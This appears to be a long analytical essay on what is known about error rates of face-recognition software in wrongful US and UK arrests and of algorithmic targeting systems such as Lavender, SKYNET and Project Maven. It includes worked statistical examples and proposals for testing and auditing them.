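**Examining the probe first.** An examiner can note which features are visible in a blurred image before seeing any candidate's face, which could suggest what to look for, and then record a decision before seeing the software's score. Stewart and Kukucka recommend delaying such information but did not test this. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study recorded a decision first and the machine still swayed them, so doing this does not prevent bias, but it does let an auditor count how often reviewers change their minds.

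A second reviewer should not know the first one's answer, because a human decision can sway people as much as a computer's. Even then, the two reviewers' errors may not be independent. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, separate groups of people largely agreed on which pairs of strangers looked alike, with correlations of about 0.9, although there were only 16 such pairs.

Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches on average. If all false matches are equally difficult, two independent reviewers both accept 1% of them. But suppose a tenth of the false matches are close look-alikes, and each reviewer accepts 90% of those and only about 1% of the rest. Then both reviewers accept about 8% of all false matches, so the second reviewer catches less than a fifth of the errors that the first one let through.

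**Planted cases.** White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to the candidate lists staff review at work, which would show how often staff miss them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding known innocents, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime, because picking one is certainly an error. If four of eight candidates are planted and all eight look equally similar, each pick of a planted face implies about one wrong pick from the other four. The estimate will be too low if the planted faces are less similar than the others. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert, but neither paper measured this.

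### Testing the person and the machine together

None of these experiments gives an error rate that a police force could adopt as its own. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* notes that biometric testing standards do not consider combined human and machine performance. Measuring it requires a black-box study of the two together:

1. Fix the software version, gallery, threshold, screen layout and time allowed for review, and use the staff who do the real work.
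2. Collect probes of known people that resemble those in real cases. Remove some of these people from a copy of the gallery.
3. Run the searches and keep the software's own false matches. Random pairs of strangers would be too easy.
4. Mix these with correct matches in the proportion found in real work, and slip them into the reviewers' normal caseload without telling them.
5. Randomly assign some reviewers to see the software's scores and others to work without them, to measure how much the display sways people.
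6. Count how often the whole process names the wrong person or misses the right one. Also report the share of false matches that reviewers caught and the share of correct matches that they rejected.

If the software returns a stranger in 1 of every 1,000 searches for absent people, the test needs about 300,000 searches to produce 300 false matches. The software can run these unattended, so people only review the 300 matches. If they accept 30, the combined false positive rate is about 1 in 10,000. If they accept none, their true acceptance rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule, which gives a combined rate of up to about 1 in 100,000. The software's and reviewers' rates can be multiplied because the reviewers judged the software's actual mistakes.

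These figures don't include the uncertainty in the software's own error rate, and they depend on the assumption that the 300 cases are independent. As in any black-box study, the report should state how many different people and reviewers were involved, and give each reviewer's results. The force would have to repeat the test after a software update, because a new version may return strangers that the force's reviewers find harder to reject.

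## What error rates were known when people were arrested on face matches?

No police force in the cases below is known to have tested its software and reviewers together. In the American cases, there is no sign that any officer or judge saw an error rate before the arrest. They had at most a name, a photograph and, in some cases, a percentage.

### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, a program that compares faces with billions of photographs from the internet. The search returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*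 (2026).

West Fargo's police had searched with the photograph on the fake card. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives wrongly assumed the search had also used the banks' surveillance pictures. He pointed out that someone who uses a fake card may not be the person pictured on it.

It is unclear whose face was on the card. If the forger had copied a picture of Lipps, the software matched the card correctly, but the match didn't show who was standing in the bank, and a false positive rate doesn't cover that kind of mistake. If the picture showed somebody else, this was an ordinary false match, which is easy to get from such a large gallery. With 3 billion photographs and one false match per billion independent comparisons, about 95% of searches for someone who is not in the gallery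 would return a stranger.

According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps resembled the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps says in her lawsuit that her build, face and tattoos were different. West Fargo police, who had the same search result, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

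News reports give the length of her detention as 108 days, more than five months, or six months. The dates explain most of the difference:

| Date | Event | Days since arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Police arrest Lipps in Tennessee | 0 |
| 20 October | Tennessee tells North Dakota that she has waived extradition | 98 |
| 30 October | Officers take her to North Dakota | 108 |
| 24 December | The jail releases her | 163 |

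The 108 days, a figure Lipps gave to NewsTalk 98.7, cover only her time in Tennessee. She then spent 55 days in North Dakota. The total was 163 days, or five months and ten days, which "six months" rounds up.

How much of this time resulted from the face match is disputed. Fargo police told reporters that the July arrest was for a probation violation, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. Lipps's own complaint also describes a delay while Tennessee authorities dealt with alleged probation violations. But Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that a North Dakota judge had signed a warrant for the fraud charges on 1 July, and that her lawyers have seen an email notifying North Dakota officers of her arrest the day it happened. The match therefore accounts for at least the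 55 days she spent in North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond, and at most all 163 days.

The charges were dismissed after Lipps's lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, but prosecutors can file them again. In March 2026 Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September, as Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. The city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

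### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl under 12 out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The following account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Robert Dillon's lawsuit. It gives his side of the case, and no court has ruled on it yet.

An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance footage. In the photographs, the suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the face search on these photographs instead of a clean copy of the video. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the search "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

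Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the probe image was. Nothing indicates that O'Connell asked, or knew which algorithm had produced the score. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was 100% sure, but her identification added little evidence because the software had already selected him for looking like the man on the video.

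The judge who signed the arrest warrant read about the "93% match" and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, the application left out several facts that pointed the other way:

- The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer.
- Dillon lived in Fort Myers, and said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach.
- He had told O'Connell about a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
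- Licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either of his vehicles around the day of the crime.

Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later, on 24 October (the complaint's figure of 69 days does not match its own dates). He says that he could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent, and that people who recognise him still ask about the case.

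### What could "93%" mean?

Some face recognition programs report similarity scores as percentages, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. Nobody has explained publicly how the program arrived at 93% for Dillon. These are some of the things such a number could mean:

| Possible meaning of "93%" | What would follow |
|---|---|
| A cosine similarity of 0.86, moved from a scale of −1 to 1 onto a scale of 0 to 100 | Nothing, until somebody compares it with the scores that strangers get |
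| The score is higher than 93% of scores between strangers | 7% of strangers would score at least as high |
| The images are 93% likely to match if same-person and different-person pairs are equally common | The likelihood ratio is about 13 (93 ÷ 7) |
| In the developer's tests, 93% of top candidates with this score were the right person | The figure holds only for similar images, and only if the person sought is in the gallery as often as in the tests |

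The second meaning would make the score almost useless in a large search. One database available to the sheriff's office, called FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If 7% of them scored at least as high as Dillon's, that would be about 2.7 million.

The third meaning is the closest to a real probability, but it assumes even odds at the start. If 100,000 men could have been the suspect, a likelihood ratio of 13 gives Dillon about a 0.01% chance of being him. Reaching 93% with that many candidates would require a ratio of about 1.3 million, which seems unattainable from a photograph of a screen showing a blurred face in shadow.

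Even if the 93% had been correct, it would only have been a starting point for the investigation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the restaurant's regular customers live over 300 miles away, but 30% of the strangers a statewide search might return do. Dillon's address would then be 30 times as likely for a wrong match as for the right man, which would lower the chance that he was the right man from 93% to about 31%. The negative result from the plate readers would have lowered it further, though probably not by much, since such readers miss many cars.

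Police arrested Jason Killinger, a truck driver, at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 after software reported a "100% match", according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. The match was wrong, so the 100% could not have been the probability that it was correct. Testing whether a 93% score is a probability would take many searches with that score, because some mistakes are expected. If it is, about 93 in 100 of those searches should name the right person.

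### Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face-matching software. The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man, according to Uniting Now (2026) in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*.

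At least one of the results was wrong unless the two records belonged to the same person. Kilmer could have known this without any error rate. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose him, and no similarity score has become public. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), citing Reuters, reports his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages suits unless they broke clearly established law.

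Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit normally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this isn't a finding that Kilmer broke the law, and he denies wrongdoing. As reported, the ruling is about missing corroboration and sets no standard for how accurate a program must be. That emphasis seems right, since even a very accurate program can return the wrong person.

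### A British arrest

British police do not need a judge's warrant for most arrests, so a face match can lead to custody without anyone outside the force seeing the match. The Guardian reported in early 2026 that Thames Valley Police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. A face search using footage of the burglar had returned his custody photograph. Police held him for nearly ten hours.

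The force apologised for the distress but denied racial profiling. It said officers had compared the footage with his photograph themselves after the software produced the match. The arrest was therefore an error by both the software and the officers, whose comparison was not an independent check.

In this case, unlike the American ones, relevant error rates were already public. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the software behind the national police database had come out the month before. At some thresholds, the software produced more false positives for Asian faces than for White faces, which was a reason to be careful with a match to a man of South Asian background. But the test used good photographs and a much smaller gallery, so nobody could have used its error rates to calculate the chance that this match was wrong.

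### "Only a lead"

Police forces usually answer criticism of these arrests by saying a match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls results "strictly investigative leads", and under Florence's policy a match alone cannot establish identity. After Dillon sued, the sheriff's office that runs FACES said results are never "matches" and O'Connell had been wrong to arrest someone solely because of a search result. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

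Yet according to O'Connell's notes, a sergeant in Waters's own office reported the "93% match". The Jacksonville Beach police said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to issue a warrant. In Reno, the officer who arrested Killinger has accepted full responsibility. He testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

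Defenders of the technology can fairly say that these officers broke or ignored their own rules. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that most such failures involve both technology and people. Better detective work would probably have cleared Lipps, Dillon and Osorio before their arrests, whatever the software's error rate.

But police still need an error rate under this rule, because the amount of corroboration an officer needs depends on how likely the lead is to be right. Suppose a police force wants to be 90% sure before an arrest. If half of its leads are right, other evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 is enough. If only 1 lead in 100 is right, the ratio has to be 891. Dillon's lawyers complain that the Jacksonville Beach policy does not define adequate corroboration, so an officer could think a photo lineup is enough. A police force would find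 it hard to write a definition without knowing how often its leads are wrong.

### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers have used face recognition with less opportunity to check matches. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search for them in government records. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the site that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said the officials had also stated that an officer could ignore evidence of US citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner.

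That is the opposite of a lead-only policy, and it would be hard to justify even with a very low error rate. A birth certificate can be forged or belong to someone else, but it is independent of the face search, so it could expose a false match.

The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app by saying that it uses a deliberately high matching threshold. The statement gives neither the threshold nor an error rate at that threshold. The department has named NEC as the supplier, and NEC's algorithms have done well in NIST's tests, but good results on portraits don't establish the error rate on phone pictures of people who may be frightened, moving or looking away.

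In *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* (2026), 404 Media described a failure revealed by testimony in an Oregon court case. Officers photographed a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. Because the names differed, at least one had to be wrong. Most people are scanned only once, so officers have no second result to compare.

One case does not show how often this happens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. If half of those scans were of people not in the gallery, an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 50 false identifications, and an FPIR of 1 in 100 about 500. Either total could leave only a handful of documented cases, because people who are stopped and then released may never learn what name the app returned.

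### Why fifteen known cases are not an error rate

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counts Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma as the fourteenth person in the US known to have been wrongly arrested after a face search. Dillon's complaint, filed in July 2026, puts the number at fifteen. That count includes Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

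These counts are certainly incomplete. The examples in Dillon's complaint do not include Osorio or Killinger, perhaps because they are based on a narrower definition of such cases. Cases also take a long time to become public. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Williams's June 2021 arrest became public in April 2026. Some wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably not be known until the 2030s.

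The known cases are also an unusual selection. Lipps, Dillon, Osorio, Williams, Richardson and Randal Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a Louisiana warrant, all lived hundreds of miles from the crime or in another state. Distance helps establish an alibi, whereas an innocent man who lives nearby and was at home alone has much less evidence to offer and may accept a plea bargain.

Some cases can't be classified as errors or correct matches. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after a FACES search. According to Dillon's complaint, the algorithm had reported low confidence. Lynch said the match was false, but could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. Deciding whether to count his case as an error would require assuming whether he or the police were right.

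To turn fifteen cases into a rate, one would need to know how many people police arrested after a face match and what share of the wrongful arrests has come to light. Neither number exists for the US as a whole. The table shows the share of arrests that would be wrong under various assumptions:

| Arrests after a face match | All wrongful arrests are known | 1 in 10 is known | 1 in 100 is known |
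|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The results differ by a factor of 1,000, so the fifteen cases cannot show that face matches are usually wrong, and police cannot cite the small number of scandals as evidence that mistakes are rare. Even a reliable estimate of the share of arrests that were wrongful would not give the software's error rate, because that share also depends on how well officers checked the matches. Calculating an error rate for the searches would require the total number of searches, including the many that led to no arrest.

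### Which records would supply it?

The Metropolitan Police publish how many alerts London's live cameras produce and how many were correct, which shows that police can keep such records. Searches made after a crime are harder to follow because several agencies may be involved. In Dillon's case, one police department took the pictures, a sheriff's office ran the search and another county's deputies made the arrest. Fargo's police leadership did not know that West Fargo had bought a face recognition system.

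Fargo has since taken a useful step. Under a temporary directive described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), a commander has to approve each search to identify a suspect and keep track of all submissions. The department's written policy, Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, also asks officers to give a case number and submit all probe images from an incident. If officers comply, the department will know how many searches it requests, but not how many of the results are wrong. For that, the agencies involved would have to keep these records under one shared case number:

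- the probe, where it came from, the software version, the gallery and the threshold;
- every candidate the search returned, with scores, and the name of the person who chose among them;
- searches in which the reviewer rejected all the candidates;
- what police did next, including any arrest and the number of days in custody;
- any later evidence about who was really in the picture.

The last item is the hardest to get because the outcome of a case doesn't reliably show whether the person was guilty. Prosecutors drop charges against guilty people for many reasons, and innocent people sometimes plead guilty. An independent auditor could take a random sample of arrests that followed a match and look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as fingerprints, phone locations or bank records. If the auditor checked 300 arrests and found that 3 were mistaken, the best estimate of the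 error rate would be 1%, with an upper bound of about 2.6%.

The auditor would not settle every case. If 3 of the 300 arrests were clearly wrong and another 30 remained uncertain, the share of wrongful arrests in the sample would be between 1% and 11%, which is a wide range but far narrower than the one in the table above.

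## What error rates are known for systems that propose targets for attack?

Few error rates for military targeting systems are public, and the best-known ones come from anonymous officers, leaked slides and a journalist's book. An auditor reviewing an arrest can look for bank records or phone locations that show who was really in a picture, but after an airstrike, the person who could have produced such evidence is usually dead, and the army that attacked him holds most of the remaining evidence.

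Some of these systems identify individual people by scoring everyone in a population on how closely their behaviour resembles that of known militants. Others detect objects, such as vehicles in drone video. A sharper picture will reveal that a detector has mistaken a rock for a truck, but no picture of a man can settle whether a program was wrong to label him a militant.

| System and published figure | Who measured it | Sample | What counted as the right answer |
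|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender (names people): 90% of those marked were correct | Israeli intelligence staff | Several hundred marked people | The staff's own judgement |
| SKYNET (names people): false alarm rates of 0.18% and 0.008% | US National Security Agency (NSA) | 7 known couriers and 100,000 random phones | The agency's list of couriers; it assumed that everyone else was innocent |
| Project Maven (detects objects): accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

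### Lavender's 90%

The Israeli military reportedly used the Lavender program in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

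About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had marked 90% of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The 90% covers only people Lavender had marked, so the other 10% is the share of marks that were wrong. If 10% of 37,000 marks were wrong, the program wrongly marked 3,700 people, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.16% among Gaza residents who were not militants. An army could truthfully publish the 0.16% instead of the 10% and sound far more careful. The check also gives no miss rate, because staff did not look for militants among the people Lavender had not marked.

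A sample of this size leaves little uncertainty from chance. If the staff found 30 errors among 300 people, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 13%. A bigger problem is whether the staff's own judgments were correct. They had to decide from intelligence files whether each person belonged to Hamas, and a senior officer told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If only 70% of the marked people were militants, and the staff confirmed all of those and wrongly confirmed two-thirds of the others, the check would still have shown 90% accuracy.

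The army would have learned more from a blind test, in which staff checked a mix of people Lavender had and had not marked, without seeing its ratings. If the staff had "confirmed" many of the unmarked people as militants, their confirmations would have been weak evidence of Lavender's accuracy.

The result also applied to one version of the list. The senior officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose the tested threshold marked 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and a lower threshold added 17,000, 30% of them wrongly. Then 19% of the people on the whole list would be there by mistake. These numbers are invented, but people with lower ratings should be wrongly marked more often if the ratings have any predictive value.

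At times the army also defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and the program then started to return police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers. A reviewer who used the same broad definition would count these people as correct identifications.

### What twenty seconds could catch

The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no female fighters, so this check could not catch a man marked by mistake. If 10 of every 100 people were marked by mistake and 2 of those 10 were women, the check would lower the share of errors from 10% to about 8%.

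Later steps added more errors. Officers said that people in Gaza often changed phones or gave them to relatives, and that the intended target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell. If Lavender was right about the person 90% of the time, the phone was still his 90% of the time, and he was at home 90% of the time, all three would be true in about 73% of strikes, assuming the errors are independent.

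According to two of the officers, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, so even a list without errors would not have protected bystanders. The 10% is only the share of wrong targets, and the share of civilians among the dead could be many times higher.

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, gives a partly different account. Three people familiar with the systems confirmed that Lavender scored people. Vetting a recommended target could take from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration. Practice may have differed between units and months, so neither 20 seconds nor five hours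 is a reliable average.

The Post also reports that commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. They therefore could not have taken Lavender's error rate into account even if they had known it.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called the program a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently. The response gives no error rate, which is consistent with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to make such predictions.

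Such scoring probably exists, despite the claim that it does not. The evidence comes from the two newspapers' sources and from footage, obtained by +972, of a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre. He described a system that looked for "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said that people made the final decisions.

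The 90% figure is much less certain than the existence of the scores, because it depends on what anonymous officers remember about an internal check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully judge any of the reports without access to the systems.

### SKYNET and seven couriers

The figures for SKYNET come from NSA slides dated June 2012 and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The agency wanted to identify al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from their phone use and travel. It had data on about 55 million phone identifiers, called "selectors". News reports often described these as 55 million people, but one person can have several phones.

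The agency knew of seven couriers' phones. It tested the program in four steps:

1. Remove one of the seven phones.
2. Train the program to tell the other six from phones chosen at random.
3. Score the removed phone and see how it ranks among 100,000 random phones, all assumed to belong to innocent people.
4. Repeat the test for each of the seven.

With the threshold set to miss half of the couriers, the program flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The agency then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

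Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000. At 0.008%, the number is 4,400. How many of the flagged phones would be wrong depends on the base rate, and nobody knows how many couriers there were:

| Couriers' phones among 55 million | Found | Share of flags that are wrong, at 0.18% | Share of flags that are wrong, at 0.008% |
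|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 81% |

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the program on, according to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016). The slides support his objection, because if the program missed four of seven couriers, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The seven may also have worked for the same network and had similar habits, which would make each easier to find than an unrelated courier.

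Ball also warned against testing a program on the records used to train it. The agency avoided this with the couriers by removing each courier's phone from the training data in turn. The slides don't make clear whether it also kept the random phones used for training out of the test. If it did not, the reported false alarm rates are too low.

The assumption that every randomly sampled phone belonged to an innocent person is less of a problem, because even if couriers had 2,000 phones in the country, a sample of 100,000 would contain about four of them.

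The agency also ran the program on all 55 million phones. The agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone. The program clearly did better than chance, but some of the 21 may have been among the extra training examples, and monitoring a phone does not establish that its owner is a courier. Nobody has published what the agency learned about the other 479.

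One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It gives his number in a US terrorism database and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera. Nextgov notes that Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report. The result may have looked like a success to the agency, but journalists travel and make calls for reasons that phone records do not show.

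The slides describe preliminary results and do not mention any strike, so they do not support headlines saying that SKYNET may have killed thousands of people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that officials chose targets with such a program alone, and much more likely that they used its output as one source among several. A program that puts 21 monitored phones in its top 500 could be useful for giving analysts leads, but using it as a basis for an attack would be indefensible.

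### Project Maven and what "accuracy" leaves out

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by training software to detect objects in drone video. It later grew into the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines many sources of data to speed up targeting. The published accuracy figures are in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an Intercept article that cites the book, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

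"Accuracy" could refer to the share of real targets that a system finds or the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks. A detector that marks 25 of them and 5 rocks finds only 25% of the trucks, but most of its marks are correct. Another that marks 90 trucks and 270 rocks finds nearly all the trucks, but only 25% of its marks are correct, so a commander using it would have three false targets for every real one.

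The figures also don't include a score for human analysts on the same video, so readers can't tell whether the software was worse than the people it was meant to help. They describe models from the programme's early years, and current ones may be far better. But the drop in performance in new terrain is the same kind of failure as in the Air Force trial, where a program was given images taken from an unfamiliar angle.

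Even a correct detection can lead to an attack on the wrong people. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home.

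The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the detection would still count as correct in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle on the road, and a better detector would have found it too.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers, to which the table adds the changes and the deaths per strike:

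| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), but this is weak evidence that strikes became more likely to harm civilians. With so few cases, a difference of this size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the likelihood had not changed.

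The comparison also cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The new rules were looser, lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike, or both.

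Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm is fair. The data also provide no good evidence that AI increased harm, although readers could take the headline, *Introduction of AI to U.S. targeting saw increased civilian harm*, to mean that it did.

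Separating March to December 2017 from the rest of the earlier period would help a little. If harm had already risen during those months, the looser rules would be the more likely cause. A much better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon could supply the data.

The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no error rate.

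### The school in Minab

On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

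These facts about the missile, the victims and the building do not establish that an AI system proposed the school as a target or checked the target before the attack. The strike became part of a debate about AI because the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI in targeting at the time. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That may well be true, but it is not evidence about what happened in Minab.

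The history of the wall suggests that somebody may have relied on an old record of the base. A human analyst could make this mistake without any software. A program trained or tested on the same record could make it too, and its developers would count the answer as correct. To find out which happened, investigators would need the target's file, including when somebody last checked the building's use and whether any program had suggested the building as a target. Until then, nobody should count Minab as an AI error or as evidence that humans make worse mistakes than machines.

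### Who decides that the dead were militants?

Official casualty figures can be a poor measure of errors, as in Somalia. By early 2020, US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians there in more than a decade, a woman and a child in a 2018 strike. Airwars estimated that at least 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, and counted 284 alleged civilian deaths in total. It also found claims that US forces had killed as many as 2,320 militants.

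If that number is accurate, civilians were about 0.1% of the dead by the official count, 3% to 6% by Airwars' minimum, and 11% if every local allegation is true. The highest share is more than 100 times the lowest, so a targeting program tested against these records would appear excellent or poor depending on which count the tester used.

Reports of harm often end without an official admission. The Intercept (2020) obtained documents in which Africa Command recorded seven reports from the first half of 2019, alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year. The Intercept's 2019 report describes an assessment that classed a dead person as a terrorist, apparently without linking them to the armed group al-Shabaab.

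Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so there is no official death toll for the 104 strikes in Somalia.

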